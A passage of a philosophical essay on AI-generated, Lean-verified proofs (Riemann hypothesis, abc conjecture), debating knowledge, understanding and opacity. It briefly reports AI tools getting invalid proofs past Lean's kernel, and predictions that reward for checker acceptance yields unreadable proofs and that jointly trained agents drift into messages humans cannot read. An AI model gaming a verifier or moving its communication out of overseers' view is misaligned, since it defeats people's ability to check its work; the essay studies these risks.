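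In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that formal verification hides the need for trust without removing it. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found ways to get invalid proofs past Lean's kernel. One was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1 eventually. The independent kernel nanoda also missed the errors because it had the same weaknesses.

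This is a serious objection, since nanoda was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. A second kernel gives less protection if both can fail in the same way. But a kernel bug matters only to proofs that rely on it. When the Riemann proof appeared, Lean's developers already knew about the summer's bugs, and six kernels accepted the compact edition. The part of the argument that people can explain also makes sense to number theorists, which would be a strange coincidence if the proof depended on a software error.

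A person who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so also notices whether the theorem itself makes sense. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that this second check disappears when a machine checks the proof instead.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the problem with Euler's formula, by which a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. Euler had no precise definition of the solids he meant. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a hundred years to settle on a definition that excludes such cases. DeMillo and Lipton mean the example as a warning about formal proofs, but it applies at least as much to human ones, because Euler's argument had this gap even though people could follow it. Lean would have required a definition at the start, though that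 definition might not have been the right one.

### Can an opaque computation give a priori knowledge?

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) reject Tymoczko's conclusion using an argument by Tyler Burge, who compared computers to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician remembers proving a lemma that morning and carries on. She doesn't first test her memory and then infer the lemma from the results. In Burge's view, she may rely on her memory without evidence that it is reliable, as long as she has no reason to doubt it, and her knowledge of the theorem is still a priori.

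Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it did what they would have done by hand. In principle, they could have said at any moment which case it was working on and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent.

A neural network is not transparent in this sense. Suppose a network has learned to classify maps by whether four colours are enough, has never been wrong in tests, and outputs "yes" for every case on Appel and Haken's list. Nobody knows what method it uses. Duede and Davey think its results would give people good inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but not mathematical knowledge. Burge says much the same about a mathematical genius with an excellent record whose explanations no one can follow.

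But if the network also writes out a formal proof, a simple, transparent program called a proof checker can confirm each inference as a person would. People then know from the checker that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true. Duede and Davey count this as a priori knowledge even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and its origin is completely opaque.

The Riemann proof fits this description well, since Lean's kernel is small enough for people to study. The condition that users have no reason to doubt the checker is harder to meet. The summer's bugs gave them a reason, which they addressed with empirical evidence from extra kernels and repeated builds. Duede and Davey could reply that such tests only confirm that the machine is doing our reasoning for us, and that this reasoning is still the ground for belief. Tymoczko would presumably say that the tests have become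 part of the ground. But both sides agree that people know the theorem, because Tymoczko never denied that the four-colour theorem was known, only that it was known a priori.

### Knowledge or the word "proof"?

Duede returned to the subject in December 2026 with the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, start from what proofs are for:

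1. A proof has to justify belief in a theorem.
2. It does so by giving reasons that don't depend on testimony, because in principle a reader can check it without trusting anyone.
3. To do this, proofs have had to be intelligible, so that people can grasp their ideas, and shareable, so that people can pass those ideas on.

According to the magazine's summary, the conclusion is that none of the AI "proofs" qualifies under a "radical new definition" of proof.

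Many philosophers would dispute the third premise. Human proofs leave out steps and often contain small mistakes, and the usual explanation for why they still work is that mathematicians could formalize them. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call this the Standard View and name Jeremy Avigad as one of its most prominent defenders. On this view, a Lean file contains what justifies the theorem, whether or not anyone can read it. Weatherall and Wolfson think that being formalizable is not what makes a proof good. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so the fact that a good proof can be formalized shows that the logicians succeeded.

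One can test whether De Toffoli and Duede are making a claim about knowledge by calling the Lean code a certificate instead of a proof. It is then hard to find anything they would have to deny about the truth of the Riemann hypothesis. By Duede and Davey's argument, people who run a transparent checker on the certificate know that the hypothesis is true.

If specialists spent the next year absorbing Liu's 700-page text and found it correct, there would be a proof by anyone's definition. But it would be odd to say that people had only then learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because number theorists could already rely on it. They would have learned why it is true, and their belief would no longer depend on software.

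This second change is a difference in knowledge, not just in terminology. Mathematicians constantly use theorems from other fields on trust, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, but they usually assume that some specialist has followed the whole argument. For the Riemann proof, they currently have to rely on a program instead. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the program without trusting Alpöge, which makes it better than testimony from a stranger, but rerunning it doesn't give them the mathematical reasons.

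Read strictly as a definition of proof, the proposal would exclude the computer's part of the four-colour proof, which most mathematicians accept. Paul Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a proof that didn't use a computer, but he accepted Appel and Haken's because "beggars cannot be choosers" (reproduced in *Coloring graphs using topology*, 2014).

The definition also doesn't separate human proofs from machine ones. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) considers two identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. If one is intelligible, so is the other. The AI proof about unit distances was intelligible enough for nine mathematicians to simplify it and explain its limits, so the magazine is wrong to dismiss all the AI proofs together in its summary.

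DeMillo and Lipton go further than De Toffoli and Duede. They think a machine proof that nobody can read does not work as a proof, and that people learn from it only whether the result was verified. Even so, that was worth learning for a question that had been open since 1859.

### What the check leaves out

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a computer called PYTHIAGORA that correctly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, they could stop proving things and just ask. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because people invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. A Lean file contains more than a true-or-false answer, but someone who looks only at whether it passes the check is in much the same position as someone who asked PYTHIAGORA.

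*The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) gives a small example of what such a person lacks. Anyone can verify by adding that the numbers from 1 to 100 come to 5,050. We can see why by writing them in a row, and again underneath in reverse order. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and one row is half of that.

The second method adds an explanation in Mark Steiner's sense. He argued in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characteristic property of the objects involved, and if we can see how the result changes when we substitute other objects. When we write the numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 21 above the same numbers in reverse, we get ten columns that each add up to 24, so the numbers sum to half of 240, or 120. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, the columns add up to 9, 6, 6 and 9, and the shortcut fails. The characteristic property is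 therefore equal spacing. Direct addition gives the right total for every list, but we have to start again each time and never see what the equally spaced lists have in common.

Other philosophers have objected that some proofs explain a result without fitting this pattern. But Steiner's test identifies what is missing in the Riemann case, because people who know only the outline can't say what a small change to the construction would do.

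Avigad describes understanding a proof as the ability to fill in details for a sceptic, pick out the key steps, say where each assumption is needed and adapt the argument to other cases. Weatherall and Wolfson report that Avigad accepts that some well-known computer proofs provide little understanding, but thinks formal proofs may offer another kind. This is plausible for some of these abilities, since a Lean file lets readers look up details and test which assumptions a step needs. Picking out the key steps is harder, because Lean's kernel checks every step in the same way.

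Kevin Buzzard sets a more demanding standard in Fortune (2026), that people understand a result only if they could work it out themselves from its main idea. Buzzard knows without a calculator that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. So understanding also helps people catch errors, including those that checking the individual steps would miss, such as a badly stated theorem.

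### Truth first and understanding later

Some theorems are useful as soon as people know they are true. Number theorists had proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean check removed that assumption from all of them at once, and nobody had to understand the proof. DeMillo and Lipton see less value in this, because the interesting mathematics in such results was already valid and hardly anyone goes back to delete the "if". They are right about the methods, but anyone who wants to use the conclusion needs the assumption to be true. Weatherall and Wolfson think a proof that nobody understands does not contribute to what mathematicians are trying to do, but they allow that knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others.

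Understanding has also sometimes come late in the history of mathematics. Mathematicians used Euler's formula for about a century before they knew exactly which solids it covers. They calculated with derivatives and integrals from the seventeenth century on, but had no rigorous account of limits until the nineteenth. These examples show that people can do good work with tools they don't fully understand. They are weaker evidence about machine proofs, because Euler and the early users of calculus had the ideas and lacked precise definitions, while people with a Lean proof that nobody follows lack the ideas even though the definitions are precise.

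The four-colour theorem is a closer but less encouraging precedent. People have known for fifty years that it is true and have made the proof simpler and more useful, but they still can't explain in a few sentences why four colours are enough.

Srivastava asks what would have happened if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover the ideas that made the human proof important. It is unclear whether they would have tried. DeMillo and Lipton cite Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from exploring other routes to a result. However, Erdős and Atle Selberg found their elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, half a century after the first proof.

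The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that people began rewriting its proof within days. For less famous theorems, Park proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions at mathematical institutes for people who reconstruct and simplify major machine proofs. Residents would have to produce an explanation instead of a publication. Park worries that universities and funding bodies will otherwise decide they no longer need to pay anyone to understand proofs, since machines can find and check them.

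## Could a machine's mathematics be beyond human understanding in principle?

A machine's proof may be opaque because it has too many steps for anyone to follow, because it depends on concepts that people lack, or because nobody has tried to understand it yet. These causes can occur together, and they are hard to tell apart at first. If institutions stop paying people to study machine proofs, some will stay opaque for lack of readers. It would be a more serious limit if people studied a proof for years and still could not understand it.

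### Neglect, bulk and missing concepts

If people don't understand a result only because they have neglected it, this becomes clear once somebody does the work. In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, working with a language model, solved number 1196 on the list of Erdős's problems. Gamburd recounts that Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman interpreted the solution and made it readable. A larger group then wrote a paper about its key idea, which also led to a cleaner proof of another of Erdős's conjectures. Most of OpenAI's October papers have had no such attention. According to the Xena post, nobody had systematically tested their Lean code as of November.

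The length of a proof depends on how it is written. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture takes up a few hundred printed pages. Yu and Jia put the formal version at about half a million lines of code, which the proof assistant expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At a thousand steps an hour, one person would need a century or more of full-time work to read them. But mathematicians could explain Hales's strategy to one another without reading any of these steps. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, is long even in print, at about ten thousand journal pages. No one has read them all, but at least one specialist has understood each part.

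Missing concepts can make even a short calculation baffling. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4 it gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121, although no number they knew had a negative square. The equation has the perfectly ordinary solution 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed how to get from the formula to the solution by calculating with √−1 as if it were a number:

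(2 + √−1)³ = 2 + 11√−1 = 2 + √−121.

The two cube roots are therefore 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. People had lacked the concept of a complex number, but they acquired it. Machine mathematics would be beyond human understanding in principle only if it needed concepts that people could not acquire however long they tried.

### How long can a shortest proof be?

Logicians have proved that very long proofs are sometimes unavoidable. If a formal system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and proves nothing false, then for any function f that a computer can calculate, some of the system's theorems have no proof in it of f(n) symbols or fewer, where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. This holds when f(n) is 2ⁿ, and also when f is a much larger function.

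To see why, suppose that such a function f existed. We could then find out whether any given computer program will ever stop:

1. Write "this program stops" as a statement in S, and count its symbols to get n.
2. Calculate f(n) and list every text with at most f(n) symbols. The list is finite.
3. Use a proof checker to see whether any text on the list proves the statement.

If the program stops, S can prove it, because the complete record of the run serves as a proof. So if nothing on the list is a proof, the program never stops. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops, so f cannot exist.

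In the same year, Kurt Gödel published a result about how stronger systems can shorten proofs. He considered a sequence of systems in which the first deals only with numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, some theorems that one system can already prove have a proof of k steps in the next system but need more than f(k) steps in the weaker one. Gödel gave no proof, and Samuel Buss published the first one in 1994.

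A single new axiom can also shorten proofs enormously. One example is the statement that no proof in S with fewer than N symbols reaches a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that, for the usual systems, every proof of this statement in S has at least as many symbols as some fixed power of N. If N is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, the proof would not fit into the observable universe. But if we add the axiom that S is consistent, the proof takes one line, because if no proof in S reaches a contradiction, then no proof with fewer than N symbols does.

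These results do not show that any particular theorem is beyond human understanding. They apply to proofs written out in a fixed system, whereas people summarize proofs and invent concepts to shorten them. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could treat each possible domino position as a yes-or-no variable and combine conditions on these variables using the basic rule behind most SAT solvers. Logicians have proved that the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with the width of the board. A person who thinks of the colours needs only a few sentences. Every domino covers one white square and one black one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which dominoes cannot cover completely.

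Yu and Jia cite results on proof length to support their suggestion that AI proofs resist compression. But those results concern the shortest possible proof, and a machine's first proof is often much longer than that, as the Riemann proof was before it was shortened.

A shorter proof in a stronger system does not necessarily help anyone understand the theorem. For example, we could add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. A new axiom or concept explains something only if people have a separate reason to accept it and can see what it contributes.

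### Have there been revolutions in mathematics?

Kuhn and Feyerabend introduced incommensurability to describe scientific revolutions, which raises the question of whether mathematics has had any. In 1975 the historian Michael Crowe proposed ten "laws" about how mathematics changes, and the last was that revolutions never occur in mathematics. For Crowe, a revolution has to overthrow something and discard it for good. Chemists gave up phlogiston, for instance, but mathematicians kept Euclid's theorems after discovering other geometries. Crowe did allow for revolutions in notation and standards of rigour, which he did not consider part of mathematics itself.

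Another historian, Joseph Dauben, replied in 1984 that a revolution can keep the old theory and still completely change its place in mathematics. His examples included the Greek discovery of incommensurable lengths and Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, which some of Cantor's leading contemporaries rejected. In Cantor's theory, an infinite collection can be the same size as a part of itself, which had seemed absurd. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, giving every whole number its own even number with none left over.

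Crowe and Dauben disagree partly about what to call a revolution. For the question about machines, it matters more that in both of Dauben's cases people learned the new concepts and could still explain the old ones. The Greeks even found a translation for the side and diagonal of a square, the lengths that gave incommensurability its name, by comparing their multiples. Five diagonals are slightly longer than seven sides, and twelve diagonals are slightly shorter than seventeen sides, so the ratio of diagonal to side lies between 7/5 and 17/12. Larger multiples narrow this range as far as one likes. Eudoxus built a general theory of ratios on such comparisons.

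This history favours convergent realism, but historians can study only concepts that somebody managed to learn, so any concept beyond human understanding would be missing from the record.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The best-known human proof that most experts could not absorb concerns the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, much smaller than c, which is 128. The conjecture limits how far c can exceed r. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.1, there is a constant K for which c is always less than K × r^1.1.

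In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, describes how Mochizuki tried to loosen the link between addition and multiplication by constructing separate mathematical "universes", and how readers could not make sense of the result. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the claimed proof with Mochizuki. In their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they identified what they considered a fatal gap at a central step. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating several copies of an object as identical when the theory keeps them distinct. A journal at his own institute published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued.

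Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes an entrenched dispute that is extremely hard for outsiders to follow. Some mathematicians are now trying to dissociate anabelian geometry, the field from which Mochizuki's theory grew, from the dispute. In December 2026, Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* still called it unresolved.

Mochizuki and his critics have talked past each other much as Kuhn described for rival scientific theories. But Scholze and Stix understood enough to point to a specific step, and the simplest explanation for why others have not absorbed the proof is that this step does not work, in which case there is no proof to understand. Readers could not be sure, because nobody had verified the proof independently of understanding it. If Mochizuki had supplied a complete formal proof, experts would have known that any remaining difficulty was in their own understanding.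 Machine proofs checked in Lean are therefore a better test of incommensurability than Mochizuki's papers.

The conjecture may soon have a different proof. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved it along with several other famous conjectures in number theory. A day later they had released only the statements, with a Lean placeholder where each proof should be. Alpöge wrote that the key thing they had sought and found was "the right definition". According to 鹭羽, one item on his list is a candidate definition of objects called absolute shtukas, and Alpöge is certain that Scholze and his collaborators reached that definition first. If he is right, people had already found one of the concepts that he and Claude reached. Convergent realism predicts this, although both groups drew on the same literature.

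### What the AI cases can test

The AI results so far are not a fair sample of what machines might do, partly because people chose nearly all the problems. The Riemann hypothesis uses nineteenth-century concepts, so anyone trying to understand a proof of it would at least know where the argument has to end. Questions that a machine chose itself might be much stranger. People's choice of problems therefore skews the sample towards convergence, but perhaps not by much, since a proof can pass through unfamiliar concepts between a familiar question and its answer, as Bombelli's calculation did.

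The training data probably matter more. A language model trained on most of the mathematical literature will tend to use concepts from it, which people will tend to recognize. The small networks that learned to add on a circle are cleaner evidence because they were trained only on sums, without any human writing. But addition modulo 113 is so simple that there may be few other good ways to do it.

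Every definition in a proof checked by Lean is a finite text built from notions that people have already defined, so a reader can always translate it into familiar terms. However, the translation may be too long to keep in mind, and the reader may not see what the definition is for. Henri Poincaré observed that there is more to playing chess than knowing the rules for moving the pieces. The theoretical physicist David Ruelle imagined discussing mathematics with a visitor from outer space. In Gamburd's summary, Ruelle concluded that human mathematics is like a labyrinth with paths as wide as a human memory. People might be unable to grasp a concept with too many interacting parts, even if they could define it exactly. It would then be hard to tell whether they were held back by the amount of detail or by the lack of a concept.

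The recent results are so new that they skew the sample the other way, towards opacity. Mathematicians took more than two centuries after Bombelli to become comfortable with complex numbers, and the Riemann proof is only a few weeks old. Each large release also draws readers away from the one before. Whichever view is correct, we should therefore expect quick successes with familiar ideas and a growing number of unexplained results. Results that went against these tendencies would be more informative, such as a human concept that a machine reached without any human mathematics, or a verified proof that capable specialists had studied for years and still could not explain.

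### Predictions of unreadable proofs and untranslatable concepts

Gamburd expects machines to produce unreadable proofs "before too long". The argument is that developers reward a system when a proof checker accepts its proof, whether or not anyone could read it, so nothing steers the system away from proofs with an enormous number of cases or a hopeless tangle of connections.

Two months after Gamburd finished the essay, the first version of the Riemann proof seemed to confirm its prediction, but only for a few days. Gamburd mentions that Timothy Gowers judged machine proofs to be badly written but not unreadable. Developers can reward brevity, as FunSearch did with its code, or pay experts to grade the writing. The prediction is mainly about bulk, and a theorem whose first proof is unreadable may still have another that people can follow.

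Pierucci and colleagues make a different prediction, about concepts. They point out that a network's internal states have far more possible properties than anyone could describe. If ten units can each be on or off, there are 1,024 possible states. Any set of states counts as a property, so there are 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. In an idealized network with infinitely many states, Cantor's work implies that there are more properties than finite descriptions, so most properties have no description in any language. They accept that nearly all of these properties are arbitrary and useless, and they consider it an open question whether trained models use any that people cannot describe.

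The argument could apply to the way a system finds proofs, but not to the definitions in a formal proof, which are finite texts. When searching for a proof, a model might choose its next step using an internal distinction that never appears in the finished text. People could then understand all the model's proofs without knowing how it found them.

Pierucci and colleagues would look for three signs of such a distinction: researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly, altering it reliably changes what the model does, and every attempt to put its meaning into words remains weak or unstable. The last sign is the hardest to interpret, since a poor description may only mean that nobody has found the right words yet. Their examples are all hypothetical.

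They also expect models that train together to drift away from human language. In earlier experiments, agents that started with ordinary language changed it considerably when researchers rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof exchanged 2.7 million messages, by the company's count. If developers trained such agents together and rewarded only accepted proofs, the messages might become unintelligible while the final proof remained ordinary Lean code.

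In a 2022 essay that Gamburd discusses, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh asked how automation changes what people value. He imagined a machine called Alephzero that had taught itself the graduate textbooks overnight. He set aside whether it could reach mathematics beyond human comprehension, because he was interested only in its effect on people. He thought that effect could be large, because machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". With the chessboard, for example, thinking of the colours saves a person an enormous search, but someone whose computer can do the search in a second might have less reason to look for the idea, or to admire whoever finds it.

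If mathematicians come to value different concepts for this reason, those of today and of the near future might find each other "almost mutually unintelligible, at least without a great effort". That gap would be between generations of people, and the final qualification suggests that they could still close it. Venkatesh also regards communicability as part of what defines mathematics, so on his view an insight that nobody could communicate would not count as mathematics. This answers the question by definition, but a machine could still use such an insight to prove theorems.

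### A system that chooses its own definitions

Peter Sarnak's test goes furthest in removing human influence, because it requires a system to settle Ramanujan's conjecture without any human theory. The test is named after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. If a system passed, Sarnak writes, people would know that statements of great interest were true without understanding why. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the system might have invented the same theory that people did, and number theorists would recognize it. To complete the experiment, people would still have to try to learn what the system had invented.

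Developers could run a smaller experiment than asking a machine to reinvent decades of number theory. They could give a system a proof checker, some basic axioms and a large supply of randomly generated simple statements, but no textbooks or library. The system could introduce any definitions, and it would earn more reward for keeping the total length of its proofs and definitions short. A definition would therefore increase the reward only if it shortened many proofs. A system working on whole numbers might save space by defining primes, for example. It might also define a property that no mathematician has named.

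The developers should run several systems of different designs. Convergent realism predicts that most useful definitions would match human ones, or at least match across systems and be easy to learn. Researchers could test whether a definition is useful by deleting it and measuring how much longer the proofs of new statements become. This test corresponds to the second sign that Pierucci and colleagues look for, and it would be easier to interpret than an experiment on a network's weights because the definition is written down.

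Mathematicians would then spend perhaps a year studying the definitions that matched nothing they knew. To show that they understood a definition, they would have to predict which new statements it helps to prove and use it in their own proofs. A comparison group would study human definitions of the same length from a field they had never worked in. If both groups failed, the definitions were probably too long or the year too short. If people learned the unfamiliar human definitions but not the machine's, it would be more likely that they lacked a concept, though this would not prove that nobody could ever learn it.

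The definition behind Alpöge's December announcement could provide a rougher test sooner. People guided the search and the model could draw on the literature, so the definition is more likely to use familiar ideas. But if it turns out to be new, number theorists will have a strong reason to study it, and a failure to understand it would probably not be due to neglect.
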